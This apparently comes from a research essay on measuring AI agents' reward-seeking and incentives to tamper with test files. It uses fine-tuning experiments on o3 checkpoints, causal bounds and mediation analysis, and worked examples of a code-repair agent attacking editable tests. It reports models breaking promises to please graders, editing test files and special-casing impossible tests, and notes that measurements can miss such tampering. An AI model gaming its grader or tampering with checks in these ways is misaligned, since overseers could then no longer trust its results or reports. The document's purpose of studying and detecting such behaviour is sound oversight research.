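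Motives are harder to identify than effects. A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, or discuss the grader at length and then do something unrelated. On tests for reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The two checkpoints responded very differently when their beliefs changed, but anyone relying on those figures would have judged them about equally reward-seeking.

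Transcripts are still useful for finding hypotheses to test. Højmark and colleagues discovered why their single-authority experiments had failed by reading the models' reasoning.

### Does the fine-tuning change only the belief?

The conclusion depends on the documents changing the model's beliefs about the authorities and nothing else that matters. The promise-breaking results give some reason to doubt this. After fine-tuning on either set of documents, the early checkpoint broke promises much less often than before, even when the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at the expense of honesty. If those documents had changed only the model's belief about its grader, they should not have made a reward-seeking model more honest.

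Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets made the model pay more attention to honesty and promise-keeping, because both discuss them at length. This would push the model towards honesty in either condition, even if the grader's preference still had the larger influence. The explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately, which could be done, for instance, with documents that discuss honesty without saying who rewards it.

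If the explanation is right, the 40% and 24% are poor estimates of how often the early checkpoint would normally break its promise. Comparing them can still be informative, because an effect common to both conditions largely cancels out. It may not cancel exactly in percentages, since a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. Højmark and colleagues therefore measure coding-style gaps on a scale based on odds, and the same scale can be applied to the promises. Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. A general push towards honesty is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

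Fine-tuning also weakened some of the dispositions the method is meant to measure. The three models trained to please a particular authority sided with that authority in 67–72% of held-out test cases before fine-tuning and 37–46% afterwards, although each still favoured its own authority over the others. The gpt-oss-120b model that had learned to edit test files did so in only 2% of runs after fine-tuning, the same rate as the original model, but it still cheated by writing special cases for an impossible test. Overseers trying to measure test-file tampering could therefore suppress it by using this method.

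Another possibility is that the late o3 checkpoint was better at recalling the documents, since it mentioned their contents more often while working. Højmark and colleagues repeated the coding-style analysis using only runs in which the model correctly recalled the preferences in its reasoning, and on average the gap still grew. But this check loses part of the advantage of an experiment, because the fine-tuning itself affects which runs mention the documents, so the remaining runs may differ in other ways. The filter also discarded at least 98.9% of the early checkpoint's runs on ten of the 14 kinds of task.

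The evidence that reward-seeking grows with training comes from a single run of one family of models. A second run with a different reward or training method could show whether the growth is typical.

### What a belief experiment leaves out

The contrastive gap compares the grader's influence with another authority's. Suppose a model follows its grader in 40% of runs, its users in another 40%, and its own habits in the rest. Swapping the grader's and users' preferences would leave its overall behaviour unchanged, so the gap would be zero even though the model is quite sensitive to its grader. A gap of zero could also mean that the documents failed to change the model's beliefs. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find a recipe that worked reliably.

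Pleasing a grader also differs from tampering. A model that uses double quotes because it thinks they score well doesn't interfere with the reward process. To measure the repair agent's disposition to tamper, overseers would need documents that change its belief about *where the score comes from*.

Even a perfect version of this experiment would not reveal whether the set-up rewards tampering. To find that out as well, the overseers could vary the belief and the scoring itself independently:

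| What the agent believes determines the score | What actually determines the score |
|---|---|
| The editable file | The editable file |
| The editable file | A protected copy |
| A protected copy | The editable file |
| A protected copy | A protected copy |

Overseers can tell whether the agent attacks the editable file because it expects a reward by comparing rows with the same scoring but different beliefs. To see how much its pass rate depends on which file they use, they can compare rows with the same belief but different scoring. If the agent attacks only when it believes the editable file counts, and passes more often only when that file actually counts, the overseers have evidence that the agent is disposed to tamper and that the set-up rewards tampering.

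## The case for bounds instead of exact answers

Overseers can decide whether to lock a test file without knowing exactly how many passes depend on access to it. If they would lock it whenever the share exceeds 10%, knowing that the share is between 30% and 60% is enough. Similarly, an instrumental control incentive is defined by a difference between two averages, so a range for one that excludes the other is enough to show that the incentive exists. Supporters of bounds accept that several models can fit the same data and still give different values for a cross-world quantity. They want to know how much those values can differ, whether the question concerns past scores, a set-up's incentives or an agent's future choices.

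### Worst-case ranges

James Robins in 1989 and Charles Manski in 1990 independently worked out how much we can learn about a treatment's average effect from records alone. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the result with 2,000 hypothetical HIV patients. The drug AZT is available to all of them, and 1,400 choose to take it. Of those 1,400 patients, 500 die, as do 500 of the 600 who don't take it.

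If everyone had taken AZT, the 500 deaths among the 1,400 who took it would still have occurred, and anywhere from none to all of the other 600 people could have died, so the death rate would have been between 25% and 55%. If nobody had taken it, the same reasoning gives a rate between 25% and 95%. The effect of AZT is therefore somewhere between lowering the death rate by 70 percentage points and raising it by 30.

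For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so records alone never show whether a treatment helps or harms on average. To narrow the range, researchers need an experiment or an assumption. They might assume that the patients who chose AZT were sicker and would have been at least as likely to die as the others under either option. Under that assumption, AZT lowered the death rate by at least 48 points. Researchers can't confirm this assumption from the records, because it concerns how patients would have fared on the option they didn't choose.

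Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, extended the approach to cross-world questions. They sorted cases by how each would respond to every treatment, then looked for the smallest and largest probabilities the data allow. They concluded that even ranges calculated without assumptions can sometimes be strong enough evidence for legal decisions and treatment policies.

### How many passes depend on access

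Suppose a coin flip decides whether the repair agent gets an open or a sealed test file, and the agent passes 70% of tasks with the file open and 40% with it sealed. Every run belongs to one of four types, according to what would happen in each condition:

| File open | File sealed | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | $a$ |
| pass | fail | $b$ |
| fail | pass | $c$ |
| fail | fail | $d$ |

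The share that passes only because of access is $b$, the probability of necessity and sufficiency. The trial shows that $a + b = 0.7$ and $a + c = 0.4$. Subtracting one from the other gives $b = 0.3 + c$, and $c$ can't be negative, so $b$ is at least 0.3. The runs that fail with the file sealed make up $b + d = 0.6$, so $b$ is at most 0.6. Both extremes fit the trial, with $c = 0$ at one end and $c = 0.3$ at the other. Tian and Pearl give the general formula:

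$$\max\{0,\; P(U_{\text{open}}=1) - P(U_{\text{sealed}}=1)\} \;\le\; \mathrm{PNS} \;\le\; \min\{P(U_{\text{open}}=1),\; P(U_{\text{sealed}}=0)\}$$

Between 30% and 60% of all runs therefore pass only because of access. Since 70% of runs pass with the file open, these runs make up 43% to 86% of those passes. Both ranges include honest uses of access, such as reading a function name in the tests.

Courts have used a similar calculation. When a chemical more than doubles the risk of a disease, they have often held its maker responsible, on the standard that it "more probably than not" caused the illness. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is conservative if exposed and unexposed people don't otherwise differ, because at least half of the exposed cases must then be due to the chemical, and possibly many more. Access multiplies the agent's pass rate by only 1.75, so an overseer applying the courts'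 rule would accept a typical pass, even though up to 86% of such passes might depend on access.

If access never turns a pass into a failure, $c$ is zero and the share is exactly 30%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It could easily be false for the repair agent, which may waste time attacking the file or edit the checks so clumsily that good repairs fail.

Overseers can't test monotonicity directly, because they would need to see the same run succeed with the file sealed and fail with it open. Running each task once in each condition isn't enough, since an agent that samples its output at random might also have failed on a second attempt with the file sealed. But overseers can sometimes refute the assumption using ordinary logs, where some runs have access and others don't. If access never hurts, the pass rate in those logs must lie between the trial's 40% and 70%. A rate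 of 75% would mean either that access sometimes hurts or that the logs and the trial cover different kinds of tasks. A rate of 55% would be consistent with monotonicity but wouldn't prove it.

### Combining logs, trials and background information

Logs and trials together can reveal more than either does alone. Suppose that in every 100 logged runs, the agent alters the file in 40 and passes 30 of those. It leaves the file intact in the other 60 and passes 45. In a trial, the overseers then restore the original file before each scoring, without the agent noticing, and 50 of every 100 runs pass. Runs in which the agent would have left the file alone account for 45 of these passes, so only 5 can come from runs in which it altered the file. This means that at most 5 of the 30 tampered runs that passed would have passed anyway, and between 25 and 30 of them (83% to 100%) depended on the alteration.

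Tian and Pearl describe an invented lawsuit in which such a range shrinks to a single value. In a trial, 1.6% of patients given a drug die, compared with 1.4% of those denied it. The trial alone shows only that the drug caused at least an eighth of the deaths among patients who received it. The records cover equal numbers of patients who chose to take the drug and patients who chose not to, and 0.2% of the users and 2.8% of the non-users died. The non-users who died make up 1.4% of everyone in the records, which equals the death rate expected if nobody took the drug. This means that no user would have died without the drug, so it caused every death among them. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to produce this result, and real data will rarely narrow the range to a single value.

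Overseers can also narrow a range by splitting runs according to something they measured beforehand. Suppose half of the bugs are easy and half are hard:

| Bugs | Pass, file open | Pass, file sealed | Pass only because of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 80% | 0% to 20% |
| Hard | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| All | 70% | 40% | 30% to 40% |

The overall pass rates are the same, but the range is now 10 points wide instead of 30. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) reports a smaller improvement from a breast-cancer study of 192 patients. Kuroki and Cai computed the bounds within groups of similar patients and averaged them, which lowered the upper limit from 23.7% to 16.8% but left the lower limit at zero.

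*Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves that a set of closed-form bounds is the tightest possible for treatments and outcomes with any finite number of values. Overseers could therefore use these bounds for a score that counts how many checks a program passes, as well as for a pass-or-fail score. Overseers who know only part of the causal diagram can add what they know as constraints, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* proposes.

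### Bounding the incentive

The incentive to control the test file depends on $\mathbb{E}[U_{1,X_0}]$, the average score when the agent attacks but the file is as honest work would have left it. No single experiment produces that combination. Suppose, however, that separate trials establish the following:

- Honest work alters the file in 10% of runs, and an attack always alters it.
- Attacking runs pass 20% of the time if the overseers restore the file before scoring.
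- Attacking runs pass 90% of the time if the file stays altered.

Suppose also that honest work passes less than 90% of the time, so every optimal policy attacks. The quantity to bound is

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{1,X_0}] = P(U_{1,0}=1,\, X_0=0) + P(U_{1,1}=1,\, X_0=1).$$

Each term is the probability that two events both occur in the same run, but the trials give only the probability of each event separately. If those probabilities are $p$ and $q$, the probability that both events occur is at most the smaller of the two. If $p$ and $q$ add up to more than 1, it is also at least $p + q - 1$. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds.

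| File after honest work | Probability | Attack passes with that file | Both, at least | Both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Altered | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The nested average lies between 0.1 and 0.3, while the agent's actual average is 0.9, so the incentive exists. The overseers have shown this without assuming anything about how the two worlds are related. They also know the incentive's direction and approximate size, because the agent gains between 60 and 80 points from the change an attack makes to the file.

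*On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (Miles, Kanki and colleagues, 2015) credits the formula for two-state variables to Robins and Richardson, and extends it to variables with any finite number of states. Medical researchers usually can't set the intermediate variable, so to use the formula they have to assume that no hidden cause affects both that variable and the outcome. Overseers don't need this assumption because they can set the test file directly.

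For models A, B and C, the relevant probabilities are all one half, so the formula allows any value from 0 to 1.

The formula's usefulness depends largely on how predictable the file is after honest work. The range can't be wider than twice the probability of the rarer state. If honest work alters the file in 1% of runs, the range is at most 2 percentage points wide, however the attack works. If honest work never alters it, the range shrinks to a single value. Overseers can therefore make the incentive easier to measure by fixing the build tool that overwrites the expected outputs.

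Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, derive the same formula from the Fréchet bounds and distinguish two properties of a range. A range is valid if it contains every possible value of the quantity, and sharp if the quantity could equal either end. Adding up sharp bounds for separate terms always gives a valid range, but not always a sharp one. The range in the repair example is sharp because both ends are attainable. With two intermediate variables in sequence, Breum and colleagues found cases where neither this range nor one derived by another method contained the other. Both ranges were valid, so the true value had to lie in their overlap.

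Breum and colleagues applied the bounds to a trial in which babies at high risk of peanut allergy either ate peanuts or avoided them. In the 530 babies they analysed, the allergy rate at age five was 13.7% among those who avoided peanuts and 1.9% among those who ate them. They estimated that 6.6 percentage points of the difference did not come through a particular change in the babies' antibodies. Assuming only that the trial was properly randomised, this part could be anywhere from −32 to 41 points. Assuming also that no hidden cause affected both the antibodies and the allergy, it could be anywhere from just below zero to about 26. They doubt the second assumption, since many environmental and biological factors could affect both.

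### A finite list of types

Sorting runs into types works for far more than these two problems. Hidden inputs can be anything from a random seed to the version of a library, but they matter only through the way they make each variable respond to its causes. The test file can respond to the agent's action in four ways:

- staying intact whatever the agent does
- being altered whatever the agent does
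- being altered only by an attack
- being altered only by honest work

The score depends on the action and the file, which have four combinations, so it can respond in $2^4 = 16$ ways. Any model of the file and the score, however complicated its hidden inputs, therefore amounts to a distribution over $4 \times 16 = 64$ types of run. Each experimental result fixes the combined share of certain types, and $\mathbb{E}[U_{1,X_0}]$ is also the combined share of certain types. A computer can search for the smallest and largest values of $\mathbb{E}[U_{1,X_0}]$ that agree with the data.

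Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, prove that finite models, which they call canonical, are enough to compute bounds for every causal diagram whose observed variables have finitely many values. Overseers choose a question, supply whatever logs and trials they have, and obtain the tightest range of answers that the data and the diagram allow. When one hidden cause connects all the relevant variables, the calculation is a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently. Independent hidden causes introduce products of unknown probabilities, which make it a polynomial programme.

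Polynomial programmes can take exponentially long to solve, and the number of types grows quickly. A score with five two-valued causes can respond in $2^{32}$ ways, more than four billion. Zhang and colleagues therefore approximate the range by repeatedly sampling models that fit the data. In a test with three ten-valued variables and 1,000 samples, they obtained a range of 49% to 85% for a true probability of 64%.

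*A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) shows how to tell from the diagram whether a question reduces to a single linear programme. The criterion covers diagrams in which each group of variables connected by hidden causes has at most two such causes. Cross-world questions can fail it. Suppose a treatment affects a biomarker, the biomarker affects recovery, and a hidden cause connects the treatment and the biomarker. Bounding the average effect of treatment on recovery is a linear problem, but bounding the share of patients who would recover only with treatment isn't, because that share depends on how recovery responds in two worlds at once. For questions that aren't linear, Bellot's software, partialid, has to use slower methods. The criterion weakens the objection that bounds are impractical to compute, although large diagrams with many hidden causes remain difficult.

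### Choosing what to learn next

When a range is too wide to support a decision, overseers have to choose which experiment to run next. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* ranks experiments by how much each is guaranteed to narrow the range, whatever its result. Suppose the logs show these shares of runs:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| File altered | 20% | 10% |
| File intact | 30% | 40% |

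Based on these logs alone, the share of runs that pass only with an altered file could be anything from 0 to 60%. A trial that either alters the file in every run or keeps it intact in every run would guarantee a range at most 50 percentage points wide. Running both trials would guarantee a range at most 40 points wide, and the actual results could narrow it much further.

The method treats assumptions as constraints of the same kind and puts a price on them too. Its main demonstration uses survey data from 5,833 people to bound the average effect of physical activity on avoiding diabetes. The initial range is 86 points wide. The candidates include two trials and a cross-world quantity, the share of people in whom activity would *cause* diabetes:

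| What the researchers learn | Guaranteed narrowing | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Share in whom activity causes diabetes | 44 points | 1 |
| Trial of inactivity | 36 points | 2 |
| Trial of activity | 50 points | 2 |
| The share and the trial of activity | 50 points | 3 |
| The share and the trial of inactivity | 78 points | 3 |

Used alone, the trial of activity is better than the trial of inactivity, but the trial of inactivity is better when combined with the cross-world share. Researchers who choose one item at a time could therefore miss the best pair.

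Setting the share to zero amounts to assuming monotonicity. It would place the effect between 7 and 42 points, so activity would certainly help on average. The assumption is rated half as burdensome as a trial, but that rating doesn't reflect the chance that the assumption is false, in which case the new range may exclude the true effect. A properly run trial doesn't carry this risk, apart from sampling error. If overseers put trials and assumptions on the same list, they should also report the range they would have without the assumptions.

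Finding the best set of experiments is computationally hard in general, but overseers can often discard candidates by inspecting the diagram. On the paper's test graphs, two simple checks ruled out 50% to 88% of candidates on average. The method requires a known diagram, variables with finitely many values and exact probabilities for the logged data.

### Wide ranges and small samples

Ranges are often too wide to be useful, but they can be more accurate about what a study has established. Miles and colleagues studied 6,627 HIV patients in Nigeria to learn how much of the difference between two drug regimens came from how faithfully patients took their medicine. Without cross-world assumptions, every range they obtained included zero. With such assumptions, they could get a small negative effect by ignoring the drugs' toxicity and early adherence, or a positive one by accounting for both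 and assuming that neither interacted with later adherence. Both were statistically significant, so reporting only one would have overstated what the data could show.

The range from 30% to 60% doesn't account for sampling error, since it assumes that the pass rates of 70% and 40% are exact. If they come from 100 runs in each condition, sampling error widens the range to roughly 17% to 70%. With 10,000 runs in each condition, it would be about 29% to 61%. More runs would bring it closer to 30% to 60% but could not make it narrower than that, because we can't see the same run in both conditions.

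A range calculated from few runs can look narrower than it should. Its lower end is often the largest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high, and its upper end is often the smallest of several, which tends to be too low. Breum and colleagues warn that the usual bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the data, may perform poorly when samples are small or the competing estimates are close together. They recommend exact confidence intervals where feasible.

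### Presence and absence

A range can prove that an incentive is present, as the gap between 0.3 and 0.9 did for the test file, but it can almost never prove that one is exactly absent. Proving absence would require the range to shrink to a single value equal to the agent's actual average. This requires some probability to be exactly 0 or 1, which no finite number of runs can establish. A missing path in a causal diagram does prove absence, although an existing path doesn't prove that an incentive is present.

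Attribution has the same asymmetry. Even if pass rates are equal with the file open and sealed, some passes could still depend on access, because access could make some runs pass and equally many others fail.

Ranges can still show that an incentive is small. Setting the file to the state that honest work would have produced changes the score only if the attack would have left the file in a different state. Suppose the overseers lock the file, observe 1,000 attacks and 1,000 honest runs, and see no alterations. They can be about 95% confident that each kind of run alters the file less than 0.3% of the time. If both limits hold, the two states differ in fewer than 0.6% of runs, so this attack gains less than 0.6 percentage points through the file. A gain of 0.1 points would still be an incentive under the formal definition, but overseers might reasonably ignore it.

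## Whether the incentive can be measured without comparing two worlds

A range is often enough to show that an instrumental control incentive exists, but some decisions need an exact value. For the repair agent, calculating it requires $\mathbb{E}[U_{1,X_0}]$, the average score attacking runs would get if the test file were as honest work would have left it. Overseers can't measure this average in ordinary trials. They can instead make an assumption about how the two cases are related, run a different kind of experiment, or use a definition that doesn't need the comparison.

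### What independent errors add

*Agent Incentives* assumes independent errors, so in the repair agent's model the random inputs to the file, $\varepsilon_X$, are independent of the random inputs to the score, $\varepsilon_U$. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) shows how such an assumption leads to a formula that needs only ordinary data. The argument has three steps when applied to the repair agent's variables.

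1. Split the average by the state the file would have after honest work:
$$\mathbb{E}[U_{1,X_0}] = \sum_x \mathbb{E}[U_{1,x} \mid X_0 = x]\,P(X_0 = x)$$
2. The file after honest work is $f_X(0, \varepsilon_X)$, and the score of an attack with the file in state $x$ is $f_U(1, x, \varepsilon_U)$. These share no random input, so learning $X_0$ reveals nothing about $U_{1,x}$, and we can drop the condition $X_0 = x$.
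3. The agent's choice of action is also unrelated to the other random inputs, so the runs it chose to attack are representative of all runs. The logs therefore supply both remaining terms.

The result is the mediation formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{1,X_0}] = \sum_x \mathbb{E}[U \mid D=1, X=x]\;P(X=x \mid D=0)$$

For the batch of hard bugs, the formula gives 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, the same 55% as earlier. If an attack always alters the file, the logs contain no attacking runs with an intact file, so overseers have to get the term for such runs from a trial in which they restore the file.

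Overseers who assume independent errors rule out models A and B, because each uses the same hidden coin, $W$, for both the file and the score. That leaves model C, in which the agent has no incentive to control the file.

### Why trials can't check the assumption

Trials can detect some hidden causes that influence both the file and the score. Suppose overseers randomise only the action and record the pass rate of attacking runs whose file ended up altered. They then run more attacks and alter the file themselves every time. If the two pass rates differ, such a cause exists. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, point out that this comparison tests whether the file and the score are independent only within one action. The mediation formula also needs the score an attack would produce to be independent of the state the file would be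 in after honest work.

Models A and B pass the test. The coin affects the file only after honest work and the score only after an attack. It never affects both in the same kind of run, so the trial has nothing to detect.

Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, call a variable like $W$ a cross-world confounder. They illustrate it with a hypothetical gene in people considering knee replacement. In people who keep their own knee, the gene slows walking. In people who have surgery, it can't affect the artificial joint, but it causes scarring that lowers their quality of life. Researchers could correctly estimate how surgery affects walking speed and how walking speed affects quality of life, but still be wrong about how much of surgery's benefit comes from faster walking.

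Better experimental design doesn't guarantee the assumption either. Randomising the action makes attacking runs and honest runs alike on average, but it doesn't change how $X_0$ and $U_{1,x}$ are related within each run. Randomising the file replaces $X_0$ with a coin flip. A direct check would need a crossover trial without carryover, a term Andrews and Didelez use following earlier work by Robins and Greenland. In such a trial, researchers would observe a person under one treatment, return everything to its original state, and observe the same person under the other.

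Robins and colleagues accept that passing the available test should make the assumption more plausible, since the test would detect many hidden causes. How much more plausible depends on the system. It would not be unusual for a computer to have a library version that affects the build tool in honest runs and shortcut code in attacks.

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes separating the testable part of a causal model from the part that analysts choose. Analysts keep the results of interventions fixed and then choose, rather than estimate, how outcomes in different worlds are related. For the repair agent, they would report that the answer is 1, 0 or 1/2 depending on that choice. A single number would be more convenient, but readers could think it had been measured when it depends on an assumption.

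### When independent errors aren't enough

The mediation formula can fail even if the independent-errors assumption is true. Suppose the repair agent needs administrator access. It can get access honestly by requesting it from an approved service, or it can attack by exploiting a flaw in the machine. Let $L$ be 1 if the agent gets access and 0 if it doesn't. Each method succeeds on half of the machines.

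If the agent gets access, its build tool rewrites the test file and records a new checksum, a short code that the scorer uses to detect changes. Otherwise, the file and the checksum stay as they were. The bugs are easy, so the program passes either version of the tests, and the run scores 1 if the file matches the checksum and 0 if it doesn't. An attack also earns a speed bonus of 0.1. The equations are

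$$X = L, \qquad U = \mathbf{1}[L = X] + 0.1D,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[L = X]$ is 1 if $L$ and $X$ are equal and 0 otherwise.

The remaining question is which machines grant access. Perhaps the same badly secured machines approve the request and contain the flaw, so $L_1 = L_0$. Or perhaps an old version of the service refuses every request but contains the flaw, while the new version approves every request and has no flaw. In that case, $L_1 = 1 - L_0$. These are the average scores:

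| Experiment | If $L_1 = L_0$ | If $L_1 = 1 - L_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 1 |
| Attack | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Honest work, file set to either state | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attack, file set to either state | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Attack, file as honest work would have left it | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The two versions differ only in the last row, which no ordinary trial produces. Setting the access level directly wouldn't distinguish them, because both respond to it in the same way. An attack is optimal in both, but the agent has an incentive to control the file only if $L_1 = 1 - L_0$. In that version, the file that honest work would have left never matches the checksum the attack recorded.

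The errors are independent here, because the machine's configuration is the only random input and it directly affects only $L$. But the argument for the mediation formula fails at its second step. The file after honest work depends on $L_0$, the score of an attack depends on $L_1$, and the same configuration determines both. The formula gives 1.1 when applied to the logs, because the file and the checksum match in every attacking run. That is right if $L_1 = L_0$ but wrong if $L_1 = 1 - L_0$. If the overseers instead take the attack's scores from trials that set the file, they get 0.6, which is wrong in both versions.

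Statisticians call a variable like $L$ a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it has to supply two values. The file needs the value $L$ would have after honest work, while the rest of the system needs its value after an attack. Andrews and Didelez explain that measuring $L$ doesn't solve the problem, because researchers still see only one of the two values in each case.

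One response is to estimate only the part of the effect that goes directly from the treatment to the mediator and then to the outcome, without passing through the witness. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) shows that, given cross-world independence and some further assumptions, researchers can do this even if they can't observe the witness, provided they have two suitable proxies for it. For the repair agent, however, this effect is zero in both versions, because the action changes the file only through access. The estimate therefore leaves out the route through access, which is the one the overseers were worried about.

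Overseers could instead ask whether the agent has an incentive to control access. If an attacking run had the access level that honest work would have produced, the file and the checksum would both change with it, so they would still match and the score would be 1.1. The agent therefore has no incentive to control access in either version, and the mediation formula gives the right answer because no recanting witness comes before $L$.

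### Giving different parts of the system different actions

The table of experiments on models A, B and C included only trials in which the whole system received the same action. Robins and colleagues suggest a way around this limitation, developed from an example Pearl used to explain why direct effects matter.

Suppose nicotine damages the heart only by raising blood pressure, and the other substances in cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. A person who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes then has the blood pressure of a non-smoker but is exposed to everything else in the smoke. This is the cross-world combination, and a manufacturer could produce it by removing the nicotine. Robins and colleagues therefore define direct and indirect effects, which they call separable effects, by dividing the treatment into components that someone could change separately. A trial with four groups can measure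 these effects by giving people neither component, both, or each one alone.

For the repair agent, overseers would divide the action into the instructions that reach the test file and those that reach everything else. Normally both parts are honest or both belong to an attack. They could put a software layer between the agent and its tools, so that the build tool handles the test file as it would after honest work while the rest of the system receives the attack. The file's state would then be $X_0$ and the score $U_{1,X_0}$. The average score would be 1 in model A, 0 in model B and 1/2 in model C, so this experiment distinguishes all three.

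It also makes the mediation formula testable. The formula predicts 1/2, so a result of 1 or 0 would refute that prediction. But the overseers would have to be sure they had divided the action correctly. If the instructions meant only for the rest of the system also changed the file, a result other than 1/2 wouldn't necessarily mean there was a hidden common cause.

Robins and colleagues give a medical example with a similar solution. The drug ivermectin treats river blindness, but in some patients it triggers an immune reaction that harms their sight. In a hypothetical trial, doctors assign the drug at random and a clinic treats the reaction. Outside the trial, people choose whether to buy the drug and have no clinic. People more inclined to seek treatment buy the drug more often outside the trial and use the clinic more often inside it. This inclination is a cross-world confounder, so researchers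 can't tell from records of the drug and people's eyesight how much a clinic would help people who choose the drug for themselves. They could find out by opening a clinic outside the trial, as long as people decided about the drug before hearing about the clinic. Overseers have the same difficulty with an agent that notices the software layer and changes its plan.

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) works out in general which cross-world quantities an experiment can produce. One of its examples is an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage. Auditors want to know whether a car's colour influences the system directly, apart from any effect it has on how fast people drive. They can change the car's colour in the footage after the drive, so that the system receives footage of a red car even though other drivers reacted to a blue one.

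Their rule assumes that each case can go through each causal mechanism only once. Overseers start from the quantity they want and work backwards through its causes. If they need the same variable under two different settings, no experiment can produce the quantity. Otherwise one can, provided they can change each input separately. For models A, B and C, $U_{1,X_0}$ requires the file once, after honest work, and the score once, after an attack. With administrator access added, it requires both $L_0$ and $L_1$. The overseers could tell the build tool that the agent has access and tell the scorer that it doesn't, but they wouldn't know which value honest work would have produced in that run.

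Dividing the action into an honest part and an attacking part doesn't solve this either. Access can follow either part. In both cases, the file and the checksum match and the score is 1.1, whichever machines grant access. The results of these experiments are clear, but they don't settle the original question.

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, give an algorithm that finds every cross-world quantity that a given diagram and set of experiments determine, including experiments that feed different actions to different parts of the system. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the mechanisms, no analysis can identify a quantity beyond the reach of such experiments. This excludes the probability of necessity, which requires the score of the same run both with the file altered and with it intact. According to *Optimal Experiments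 for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, researchers can use the 2025 algorithm to check whether a proposed experiment is physically possible before they consider paying for it.

Where exact answers are impossible, the new experiments can still narrow the bounds. One of them resembles a method in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which interrupts an agent just before it acts and records what it intended to do. Overseers could pause the repair agent when it is about to change the test file, then flip a coin to decide whether the change goes through. This would show how often runs pass when the agent intended the change but was blocked from making it. With only two file states, the logs and an ordinary trial already determine that figure, so the pause wouldn't narrow the bounds on attribution. It could help if the file had three or more states, such as intact, partly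 deleted and completely rewritten.

These experiments also change which assumptions overseers can test. *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim, 2025) ranks causal diagrams by how many assumptions they make about different worlds. Diagrams with more assumptions can be used to answer more questions but are harder to refute. The intermediate types include only assumptions that the new experiments could test, at least in principle. Overseers who can divide the agent's action could use one of these types for models A, B and C without assuming independence between worlds that no experiment can combine.

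### Rerunning a saved state

Raghavan and Bareinboim use the example of a patient who takes a drug to justify the rule that each case goes through a mechanism only once. An antidote might reverse the drug's effects, but the patient could have developed a tolerance, so a second test would in effect be on a different patient. Software can be an exception. If overseers copy a run exactly, including everything random that will affect it, they can put the same case through the same mechanism twice, and the 2026 limit no longer applies.

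With the administrator access, the overseers would proceed as follows:

1. Save the complete state of the machine and the agent just before it chooses an action.
2. Make one copy work honestly, and keep the resulting test file.
3. Make a second copy attack.
4. Put the file from the honest copy into the attacking copy, and score it.

The score is 1.1 if the same machines grant access under both methods and 0.1 if the opposite machines do. The overseers have seen both $L_0$ and $L_1$ for the same run, so the recanting witness is no longer a problem. They can measure the probability of necessity similarly, by scoring a run that altered its file and then scoring a copy with the original file.

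The method works only if the copies share their random inputs. Programs usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, but giving both copies the same seed may not be enough if all parts of the system draw from one sequence of numbers. For example, if honest work uses three numbers before the build tool runs and an attack uses five, the build tool gets the fourth number in one copy and the sixth in the other. The copies are then no more comparable than two separate runs. Overseers can avoid this by giving each component its own sequence.

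The agent's own sampling is harder to deal with. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a sampling program uses a random number to choose one. Two such programs can both choose every word with the right probability, but if the probabilities change and the random number stays the same, one might keep the original word where the other switches. The programs would give the same results in every ordinary trial but imply different answers about what the agent would have written in a slightly different situation. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* describes this kind of choice as arbitrary and unfalsifiable. For software, overseers can at least read the code to find out which choice its programmers made, although they may doubt that anything important should depend on it.

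Reruns also fail if anything outside the saved state affects the result. For example, a live website may respond differently to the two copies of the agent, or the first copy may change what the second one finds. Overseers can record the website's replies, but a copy that attempts an attack may send requests that an honest copy never sent, and overseers will have no recorded replies to those.

A human rater's state of mind is the clearest example of an input that overseers can't save. Suppose a rater reads the agent's explanation and then scores the repair. Overseers can't restore the rater's memory, mood and attention to what they were before reading it. If they show the same rater a second explanation, the first may influence the score, and if they ask someone else, the random inputs will be different. Averages over many raters are still informative, but they don't show how one rater would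 have responded in both situations.

Overseers can still give different actions to different parts of a system that includes human raters. They could show a rater the program from an attack together with the test report that honest work would have produced. The rater judges only once, so the experiment doesn't require a rerun. The experiment fails if the rater is the recanting witness. For example, the agent's messages might affect how much a rater trusts it, and that trust might affect both how carefully the rater checks the test file and how generously they score the program. The overseers would then need the same rater with two different levels of trust.

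### Changing the question

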